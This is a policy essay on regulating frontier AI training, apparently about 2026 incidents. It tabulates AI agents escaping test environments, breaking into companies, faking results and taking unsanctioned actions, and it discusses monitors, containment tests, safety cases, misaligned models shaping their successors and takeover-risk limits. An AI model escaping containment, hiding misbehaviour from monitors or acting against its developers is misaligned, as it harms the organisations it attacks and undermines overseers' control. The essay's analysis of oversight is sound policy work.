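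This is a good argument for a period of restricted, closely watched use before a wider release, but a weaker argument for an earlier test, because the company's tests missed the problem.

### Counting the incidents

The table is only a selection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

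| Date in 2026 | Model | Stage | What happened | Could a test at release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluation | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No, the evaluation itself caused it |
| Between April and July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and copied and deleted data | No, the evaluation itself caused it |
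| Between April and July | Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | No, and audits before release gave no warning |
| Between April and July | Anthropic research model | Evaluation | Broke into a company's systems, and stopped on realising they were real | No, Anthropic did not intend a general release |
| May and June | OpenAI research models | Training | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | No, OpenAI was still training them |
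| Before 20 July | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Evaluation inside the company | Left its closed environment and posted results on public GitHub | No, it had not reached release |
| 8 to 19 July | OpenAI research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Evaluation | Broke into Hugging Face and an OpenAI research cluster | No, OpenAI did not intend to release the main model |
| 25 to 28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Government evaluation after release | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | Unlikely, since testers had already examined both |

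At least five of the eight incidents mainly involved unreleased models. Two more, involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are harder to classify. They happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, but Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, midway through the period concerned. Only AISI's incident clearly involved models that customers already had.

Seven of the eight incidents arose from testing, and the other from training. Better containment was needed in all eight. Anthropic believes none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's agents got through barriers that were too weak. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

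These figures weaken the argument that the incidents show the law should require earlier tests, because earlier tests of the same models would probably have taken place in the same insecure environments. A law that required more testing without setting security standards for it could cause more incidents of this kind, including at government laboratories.

Besides the containment failure, OpenAI also missed an early warning. Its staff saw agents reach the internet more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody with enough authority understood what it meant. An outside evaluator with access to the training run could have raised the alarm in May. The case therefore supports outside oversight of training, with continuous monitoring and a duty to report and respond to warning signs. A single examination at a fixed date could easily have missed them. Both companies also accept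 that the models behaved badly, so stronger containment would not fully solve the problem.

### Models that help build their successors

The last route to harm is through a company's own AI research, and it doesn't require a model to break into anything. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a cycle in which a company uses each new model to develop the next one before the public has seen either. If a model with bad goals does most of this research, it can shape the goals of its successor. By the time that successor is due for release, it may be able to appear safe in any test, and the company may depend on it too heavily to hold it back. On this view, the decision that matters is whether to let the first model do research.

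It is uncertain how close companies are to this. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year is the best outside figure, but it measures the speed of progress, not the share of research that AI does.

OpenAI's unreleased long-horizon model made a small improvement to AI training. The results it posted on GitHub included a new method for training a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, so OpenAI could not take it back. The method was credited in six later records, which together cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. An Anthropic model submitted one of them. A gain on a model this small is little evidence of how well AI can design a frontier model.

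A delay at release can make this problem worse. Suppose Lumen lets Northlight do research at 1.5 times the normal speed, and Northlight uses it internally for 15 weeks before release. In that time the company makes 22.5 weeks' worth of ordinary progress. If a regulator adds an eight-week review but lets internal use continue, the figure rises to 34.5 weeks. The model available to the public and the government would then be much further behind the one Northlight uses internally.

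AI Futures Notes therefore recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a release gives competitors a tool for their own research. It also argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems too confident, because the delay gave Project Glasswing's partners a chance to find flaws before attackers had the same tool. Even so, a review that holds back only the public version does not slow the cycle inside the company, and may widen the gap.

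### Limited harm and existing law

Sceptics can argue that these incidents did little damage. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data, OpenAI says its customers were unaffected, and AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not show an industry-wide pattern, though it thought the risk was no longer hypothetical.

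The known damage was modest, but it includes only what somebody looked for. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack after the victim announced it. The incidents also became more sophisticated. Anthropic's models mostly exploited weak passwords and other basic mistakes, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and divided the work among themselves.

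A second reply is that computer intrusion is already illegal, but the law deals better with deliberate break-ins, such as an employee using an unreleased model to break into a company, than with those nobody intended. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing access without permission, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI's staff meant their agents to enter Hugging Face. The victim could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done, and only if it found out who was responsible. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know anything had happened.

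California's quarterly summaries might also have come too late, since only about ten weeks passed between the first note in OpenAI's software store and the discovery of the attack. Laws against intrusion don't cover the other dangers well. They punish a thief who takes a model's weights, but they don't require the developer to guard them, and they don't apply to a company that lets an untrustworthy model design its successor.

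## Can a model's risks be judged before it has been trained?

Before training a model, the developer already has earlier models, the computer systems it will use for the training, and a forecast of the new model's general ability, which helped it decide whether the run was worth the money. An outsider can check the forecast and inspect the systems at that stage. People who oppose checks before training often object that there is nothing to test yet, and they are partly right, because nobody can question a model that doesn't exist or set it a hacking exercise. It is also much harder to predict whether the model will have a particular dangerous skill or behave well than to forecast its general ability.

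### Forecasting from smaller models

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it assigns probability p to the actual next token, the penalty is −ln(p). The model's loss is the average of these penalties. A model that always gave the actual next token a one-in-six chance would have a loss of about 1.79.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found trends of this kind that held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A common formula for them, called a scaling law, is:

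L = c + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is a floor on the loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. The constants a and b determine how far above that floor the loss starts and how quickly it falls as compute increases. A developer estimates all three constants by training small models.

Suppose Northlight wants to forecast the loss of its model Lumen, which it plans to train with about 10^26 FLOP. It trains three small models and gets the losses in the first three rows of this table.

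| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.300 | 0.600 |
| 10^22 | 2.120 | 0.420 |
| 10^23 | 1.994 | 0.294 |
| 10^26 (Lumen, forecast) | 1.801 | 0.101 |

The loss fell by 0.180 and then by 0.126, which is 70 per cent as much. If each further tenfold increase in compute brings 70 per cent of the previous fall, the falls after the first model will total 0.180 / (1 − 0.7), or 0.600, and the loss will approach a floor of 1.700. The third model is 0.294 above that floor, and Lumen is three tenfold increases beyond it, so Northlight expects Lumen's loss to be 1.700 + 0.294 × 0.7^3, or 1.801. The three small runs together use about a thousandth of Lumen's compute.

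A small error in a measured loss matters more than it seems. If Northlight had measured the third loss as 1.998, the same calculation would predict a loss of 1.821 for Lumen. That is only 1 per cent higher, but on the original curve it is the loss of a model with about 30 per cent of Lumen's compute. Real developers train more small models to reduce this error.

OpenAI made a forecast like this for GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 says that, shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

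OpenAI left out the 15 hardest coding problems when it forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models. Such forecasts require small models to succeed occasionally, because there is no trend to extend if they always fail. Small models often do always fail at dangerous tasks, such as taking over a company network. The GPT-4 technical report also describes a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

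Even so, companies invest a great deal of money based on such trends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that after seeing consistent returns to scale around 2017, the company sought far more computing power than it had planned. It would be odd for a developer to buy chips based on a forecast and then tell a regulator that nothing can be known before training.

### Why a good forecast can miss a dangerous skill

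Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in a rare skill hardly affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from code that exploits software flaws, and Lumen's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1. This big improvement would lower the overall loss by only 0.0001, far less than the error in any forecast.

A steady improvement can also look sudden if the task has many steps, like AISI's 32-step network attack, because small gains at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing. If small models can complete some of the steps, testers can detect the improvement early by counting completed steps as well as completed attacks.

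Researchers have therefore tried to forecast scores on particular tasks directly. In 2024 Akshita Bhagia and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used small models, trained with about 1 per cent of the computing power of the final run, to predict how two larger models would do on multiple-choice tests. Their predictions came within 2 percentage points on four tests but were off by an average of about 7 points on four others. Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues at New York University re-examined published results in 2025 and found that performance on individual tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time.

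In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues forecast the abilities of AI agents, including at hacking. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The best published score by then was about 81 per cent. That error is fairly small, but the forecast covered the whole industry on an existing benchmark. A regulator would need to forecast whether a single model will have a skill that no earlier model has shown. New skills can also appear sooner than expected. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into its "Zero Energy" network, but two did.

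At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry use perplexity, combined with other tests, as the basis for shared standards to help limit how capable AI systems may become. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so Lumen's forecast loss of 1.801 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, as if the model were choosing each token from six equally likely ones. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them on internal code that others can't see.

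### Testing an unfinished model

Once training is under way, testers can run checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI let more than 100 external testers use checkpoints from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Tests of a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training tend to understate what the model could do if training ended there. For most of the run, developers usually make large adjustments to the weights, which keep the weights from settling. Near the end they make much smaller adjustments, and the loss drops noticeably. Testers can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and giving the copy a short finishing phase while the main run continues.

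The gain from the final stage of pre-training is hard to predict. Meta finished pre-training its Llama 3 models on a small amount of high-quality code and mathematics. This raised the smallest model's score on a school mathematics test by 24 per cent but had almost no effect on the largest model.

Post-training can add much more capability. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics exam from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model had already finished pre-training, so even a perfect forecast of its pre-training loss would not have revealed this gain. Testers who examined only the pre-trained checkpoint would have greatly underestimated how well the model could soon do on the exam.

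Gains in reinforcement learning may be partly predictable too. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a long training run and predicted the second half well. However, they were predicting success on mathematics problems like those in the training, and the same curve could not have predicted whether the model would start breaking into other computers to get the answers.

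Tests are therefore most useful when the model is about to enter a new phase. Testers would want to test a finished copy of the model at a few points in pre-training, the pre-trained model before reinforcement learning begins, and several checkpoints during reinforcement learning. They would also want to test again before the developer gives the model new tools or longer tasks.

Between these tests, the developer can monitor the model's behaviour during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. A rising rate is useful evidence because it comes from the model itself as it works on its training tasks, but a falling rate is more ambiguous because the model may only be hiding its misbehaviour better.

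### When company policies call for a test

The idea that a developer should test before and during training goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several laboratories and universities. Under the heading "responsible training", the paper proposed that a developer study its earlier and smaller models for warning signs before starting a large run. If the developer found any, it could delay the run, make it smaller or change the training method. It would also test at regular intervals during the run.

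The first company policies turned this into fixed intervals of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, including extra training to bring out dangerous skills. Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold. As a model grew from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's rule would have required three further tests and the other two companies' rules one each.

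An interval like this works only if abilities don't grow much between tests, which is harder to assume when a modest amount of reinforcement learning can more than quadruple a score. The current policies depend less on multiples of compute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the three companies' policies typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

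Anthropic has since moved away from that last commitment. The third version of its policy, in force since February 2026, relies on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objects that the new policy drops the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't show that its risks are acceptable, and that a separate document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

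OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, bases the company's duties on what a model can do. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous area, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This rule depends on someone testing the model early enough to know that it has reached that level. Google DeepMind's policy, revised in September 2025, requires a review of the safety argument before the external launch of any model that has reached a critical capability. The policy also requires this review for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

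None of these policies requires an outsider's approval before a training run. The companies can also rewrite them, as all three have done.

### A safety case for a training run

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether a model was safe to train before training it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. It held back its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, after the training environment had met stricter security and safety requirements.

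A month later the company proposed making such decisions routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea to training, but it calls safety cases a goal it is working towards and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

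*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already considered decisions to train as well as to deploy. It describes four kinds of argument: that the AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Before training, the argument from inability depends on a forecast of the model's capabilities. A forecast that the model may be very good at hacking undermines this argument, so the developer has to rely mainly on controls and trustworthiness.

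OpenAI's guidelines do this through alignment training, containment and monitoring. The table lists the claim behind each, the evidence described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and other accounts, and a way an outside reviewer could check the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI proposes | What a reviewer could check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training: the run will not teach the model to misbehave | Automated and manual reviews of the training data; graders that penalise cheating; tests of behaviour, with limits on how often the model may recognise a test | Submit solutions that cheat and count how many earn full marks |
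| Containment: the model cannot get out | Repeated attacks on the closed environments, the surrounding systems and any shared services, using checkpoints from frontier runs | Put the strongest existing model inside and tell it to escape |
| Monitoring: someone will notice trouble and stop it | Live monitoring of the agents' actions; tamper-proof records; an automatic pause if nobody answers an urgent alert | Stage violations without warning, time the response, and order a shutdown |

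Containment is the easiest of the three claims to check before the run, because the environment already exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A reviewer could repeat these tests. But the new model may become better at hacking than the models that tested the environment, so someone has to repeat the tests with new checkpoints as the run goes on.

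OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about that attack when it built the system, so an outside reviewer should stage attacks that the designers haven't seen.

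A real incident occurred on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted. A research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The incident weakens the claim about containment but supports the one about monitoring, and it shows why a safety case shouldn't depend on a single barrier.

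The claim about alignment training is the weakest before the run, because the behaviour it concerns doesn't exist yet. A reviewer can still find some causes of bad behaviour in advance. Suppose a reviewer gives Northlight's graders 500 solutions that copied the answer from a hidden file, and 40 of them (8 per cent) earn full marks. Even that low rate matters on a task that Lumen can't solve honestly, because only copied answers would earn a reward, so training would reinforce copying. The reviewer could ask Northlight to repair the graders and remove the impossible tasks before the run.

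OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that the graders score highly, and the monitors that check it for signs of trouble would become less useful. A reviewer can confirm that this rule is followed by reading the training code.

The safety case would go to several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. All of these people would work for OpenAI, which loses money when a run is late.

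Outsiders have begun to see some of the evidence. According to thezvi, the four evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November can receive checkpoints, source code and training data. OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases. Apollo's assessment will cover the claim that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's control. But the evaluators cannot veto a training run.

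### From the model to the training site

A safety case of this kind is about whether the site is fit to train the model, so it needs only a rough forecast of what the model will be able to do. That forecast determines how strong the containment has to be. Because forecasts of particular skills are poor, it is sensible to prepare for the upper end of what the model might do. If Northlight thinks Lumen will probably be mediocre at hacking but might be excellent, it should build an environment that could contain an excellent hacker.

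Even at the site, OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, leaving out pre-training and later use of the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the proposal far better than current practice but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a developer working through a list of risks will miss those that aren't on it. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards block it. That seems right, because a block is evidence about the site and doesn't change what the attempt shows about the model.

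Deciding what "the site" includes is a further problem. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that drawing it too tightly leaves some risks unaddressed. A safety case that covered each OpenAI agent's closed environment separately could have concluded that every environment was secure and omitted the software store they shared.

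In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project objects to any reliance on safety cases for now. He mainly criticises plans to halt a company when outside auditors reject its case for deploying a model. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let work continue, and could approve dangerous projects. He would rather slow AI research now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

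His objection is strong against any claim that a model is trustworthy, but weaker against claims about containment and monitoring, which a reviewer can try to disprove by experiment. He also complains that a case limited to deployment ignores theft of the developer's models and methods. A review of the training site could also check the security of the weights and code, which OpenAI's three claims don't directly address.

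### How reliable each judgement is

The table brings together what an outsider with good access could judge at each stage.

| Stage | Judgement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | General ability, from forecast loss | Good, if the developer trains the model in much the same way as the small ones |
| Before training | A particular dangerous skill | Poor, especially if smaller models always fail at it |
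| Before training | Containment, monitoring and security | Fairly good against known kinds of attack |
| Before training | Whether the run will produce a well-behaved model | Poor, though a reviewer can find faulty tasks and graders |
| During training | What the model can already do | Good as a minimum, but later training may add a lot |
| During training | How the model behaves | Moderate, while monitors can follow its reasoning and actions |
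| After training | What the finished model can do | The best evidence available, but still a minimum |
| After training | Whether it will behave well in use | Useful for comparing models, weak for ruling out rare or hidden failures |

A reviewer can also use the training run to check the forecast. Northlight's curve gives a loss of 1.844 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. When Lumen has used 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its total, its loss should be somewhat higher than 1.844, because it is a large model that has seen little of its data and hasn't had its finishing phase. If the loss is already 1.80, Lumen is learning much faster than Northlight predicted, and the reviewer would have good reason to ask for a pause and test the containment again.

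## How could rules reach training and use inside the company?

Rules on training could range from requiring a developer to notify the government before a large run to forbidding the run. In between, a law could require risk assessments, a secure training site, tests during the run, a waiting period before the developer uses a new model for research, or a licence. Governments could require notice, assessments and security fairly soon, because officials can check them without measuring how capable the model is. Most of the stricter rules depend on measuring capability or knowing how a company is using its chips.

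*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is the fullest proposal from a developer and covers most of this range with five principles for a law. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a markedly stronger model to help improve future frontier models. The government could also stop the training or deployment of a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

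Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set those thresholds, but that the essay proposes no values for them. Amodei wants states to be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal ones. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a company that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence.

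### Notice of a large run

The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report the run, how they protected it, who held the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster running at 40 per cent of that speed reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the government would have known which sites could host a reportable run even if a developer did not report it.

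The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's requirement that companies notify the Commission is harder to remove because it is in a statute.

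Officials can check a notice of a training run against chip sales, cloud contracts and electricity use. Stricter rules depend on these notices because officials can't inspect a run that nobody has reported, though a notice alone does not stop a run.

### A risk assessment before training or internal use

An assessment should make clear what the developer will do if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a useful kind of commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place.

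Before training Lumen, for example, Northlight could commit to stopping the run if a checkpoint took over a test network, and to restarting only after moving the weights to a cluster where no single employee could copy them. An outsider could later check whether Northlight had kept that promise. Without such commitments, an assessment may be just a long description of risks followed by approval of the project.

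Some companies already do part of this. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from its closed research environment to use by employees, and another before release. A law would extend these requirements to developers that are less willing to adopt them voluntarily.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He cites the separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. Embedded evaluators would make such gaming harder, because they could compare the assessment with what the staff were doing.

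### Security standards for the training site

California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and completely, and adopt a written safety protocol.

The bill also covered internal use. Before using the finished model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it internally beyond those three purposes.

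OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The small biological models described earlier lend the first objection some support. But both objections concern which models and uses the bill covered, so neither is a reason for safety duties to begin only at release. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still left out the duties before training.

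The case for these duties is stronger now because poor containment contributed to all eight of the 2026 incidents described earlier. In January 2025, METR had already called for more emphasis on security throughout development. A law could require specific protections that inspectors can test, such as a training cluster with no route to the internet, which OpenAI now has, and a shutdown procedure that works when used without warning. According to Diario TI, Anthropic has built tightly restricted clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Even a well-funded company can apparently overlook many such problems until it searches for them.

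Site standards would not stop a company from using its own model recklessly, but an inspector can apply them before the model exists.

### Tests during the run

A law could require a test whenever a training run reaches a set amount of computation or enters a new phase, such as reinforcement learning. In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate for tests at regular checkpoints, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already run light tests themselves.

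Full evaluations would be too slow for this. According to miclchen, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. Suppose Lumen's run lasts 100 days and the law requires four full tests. If Northlight had to stop training for each one, the tests would add 16 weeks, more than doubling the run. If training continued while testers examined a copy, Northlight would lose no time, but the results would describe Lumen as it was four weeks earlier.

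A short screening of a copy of the model would be more practical, with a power to halt the training run if the screening found something serious. Evaluators already working inside the company could screen the copy without moving the weights to another site.

### A waiting period before a model helps with research

Amodei's waiting period would stop a new model from influencing its successor before anyone has examined it properly. During the wait, Northlight could test Lumen from the first day and use it for safety work, but could not use it to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

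The cost to the developer depends on how much the new model would speed up its research:

Lost progress = (a − b) × T

Here T is the length of the wait, a is the speed of research with the new model, and b is the speed with the older model that the company must use instead. Both speeds are multiples of the normal speed, meaning the speed without AI. If Lumen would raise Northlight's speed from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal, the company loses 22.5 days of normal progress in a 75-day wait. If Lumen would raise it from 2 to 5 times normal, the company loses 225 days in the same wait. The rule therefore slows research only a little if AI barely helps with it, but a great deal if self-improvement is accelerating.

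The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a stricter rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it. If only the release were delayed, the researchers could use the model before the public got it.

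Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's forecasting model to estimate that Amodei's version, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to markedly stronger models. The estimates are very uncertain because nobody has observed such a period, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

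A design published on the online forum LessWrong in November 2026 would require a developer to file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use the model only for testing. The filing would make the start of this waiting period verifiable.

Such a fingerprint would normally be a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different code. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so Northlight would not reveal any secrets by filing it.

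Suppose the wait is 75 days and Northlight files Lumen's fingerprint on 1 March. On 20 April an auditor arrives unannounced, chooses a machine that the research staff are using, and watches as the company recomputes the fingerprint of the model on it. There are three possible results:

- The code matches a model that Northlight filed on or before 4 February. That model has completed its wait, so the staff may use it.
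- The code matches Lumen's. Only 50 days have passed, so Northlight has broken the rule.
- The code matches nothing on file, so Northlight is using a model it never declared.

Northlight's researchers could start using Lumen on 15 May. The fingerprint shows which model is on a machine, but not how people have used it. To measure whether Lumen can speed up AI research, testers must give it research problems, and it may solve one. An auditor would therefore also need records of the tests, and the law would have to keep useful answers from the research staff until the wait was over.

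Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work. The trial would be more convincing if METR, whose staff already work inside the company, checked those decisions and reported on them.

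### Licences and the power to stop a run

A licence requirement holds up training when the regulator does nothing. Suppose the responsible agency loses half its staff while Northlight is preparing to train Lumen. Northlight has to wait if it needs a licence, but it can start on schedule if the agency only has the power to block a run, as Amodei proposes.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed that governments oversee the creation of safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have some means of enforcing the standards. Governments could, for example, require a licence to deploy a frontier model, or even to develop one. Anderljung and his colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and warned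 that large companies might capture the process.

Licensing each training run would be hard to do fairly, because the agency would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Approval without published criteria caused confusion over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, even though those models were finished. Licensing the training site seems more workable. An agency could certify that a site can contain models up to a given level of hacking skill, and the developer would need a new certificate before exceeding that level.

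This would also clarify Amodei's idea of stopping a run when safeguards lag. Suppose the agency defines four levels of hacking skill, and Northlight's site is certified for level 2. If a checkpoint reaches level 3, Northlight has to pause the run until the site passes a harder inspection.

Westover thinks rules of this kind may take effect too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. An agency could allow for this by requiring level 3 protections as soon as a model reached level 2, though it would still have to define the levels correctly. Lifland expects disputed judgements but still wants the government to have the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their profits against public safety.

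### Caps, pauses and a ban

Limits on how companies use their computing power would make many judgements about individual models unnecessary. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each frontier company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

Since safety and capability research overlap, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. The rules would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders or training on their customers' data, because either would turn the 70 per cent back into a source of progress.

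If the customers' share rose to 100 per cent, the rule would in effect be a pause on frontier training. People could keep using existing models, and companies would keep earning money from them. The group considers a pause the simplest option to introduce, but only as a temporary measure until better rules are ready.

It also describes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, with an illustrative limit of 1 per cent per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 per cent. The group calls this limit enormously high, and proposes it only because the same example puts the risk of unrestrained development at 75 per cent. No established method can distinguish a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent, so a company and its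 assessors could argue about the figure indefinitely.

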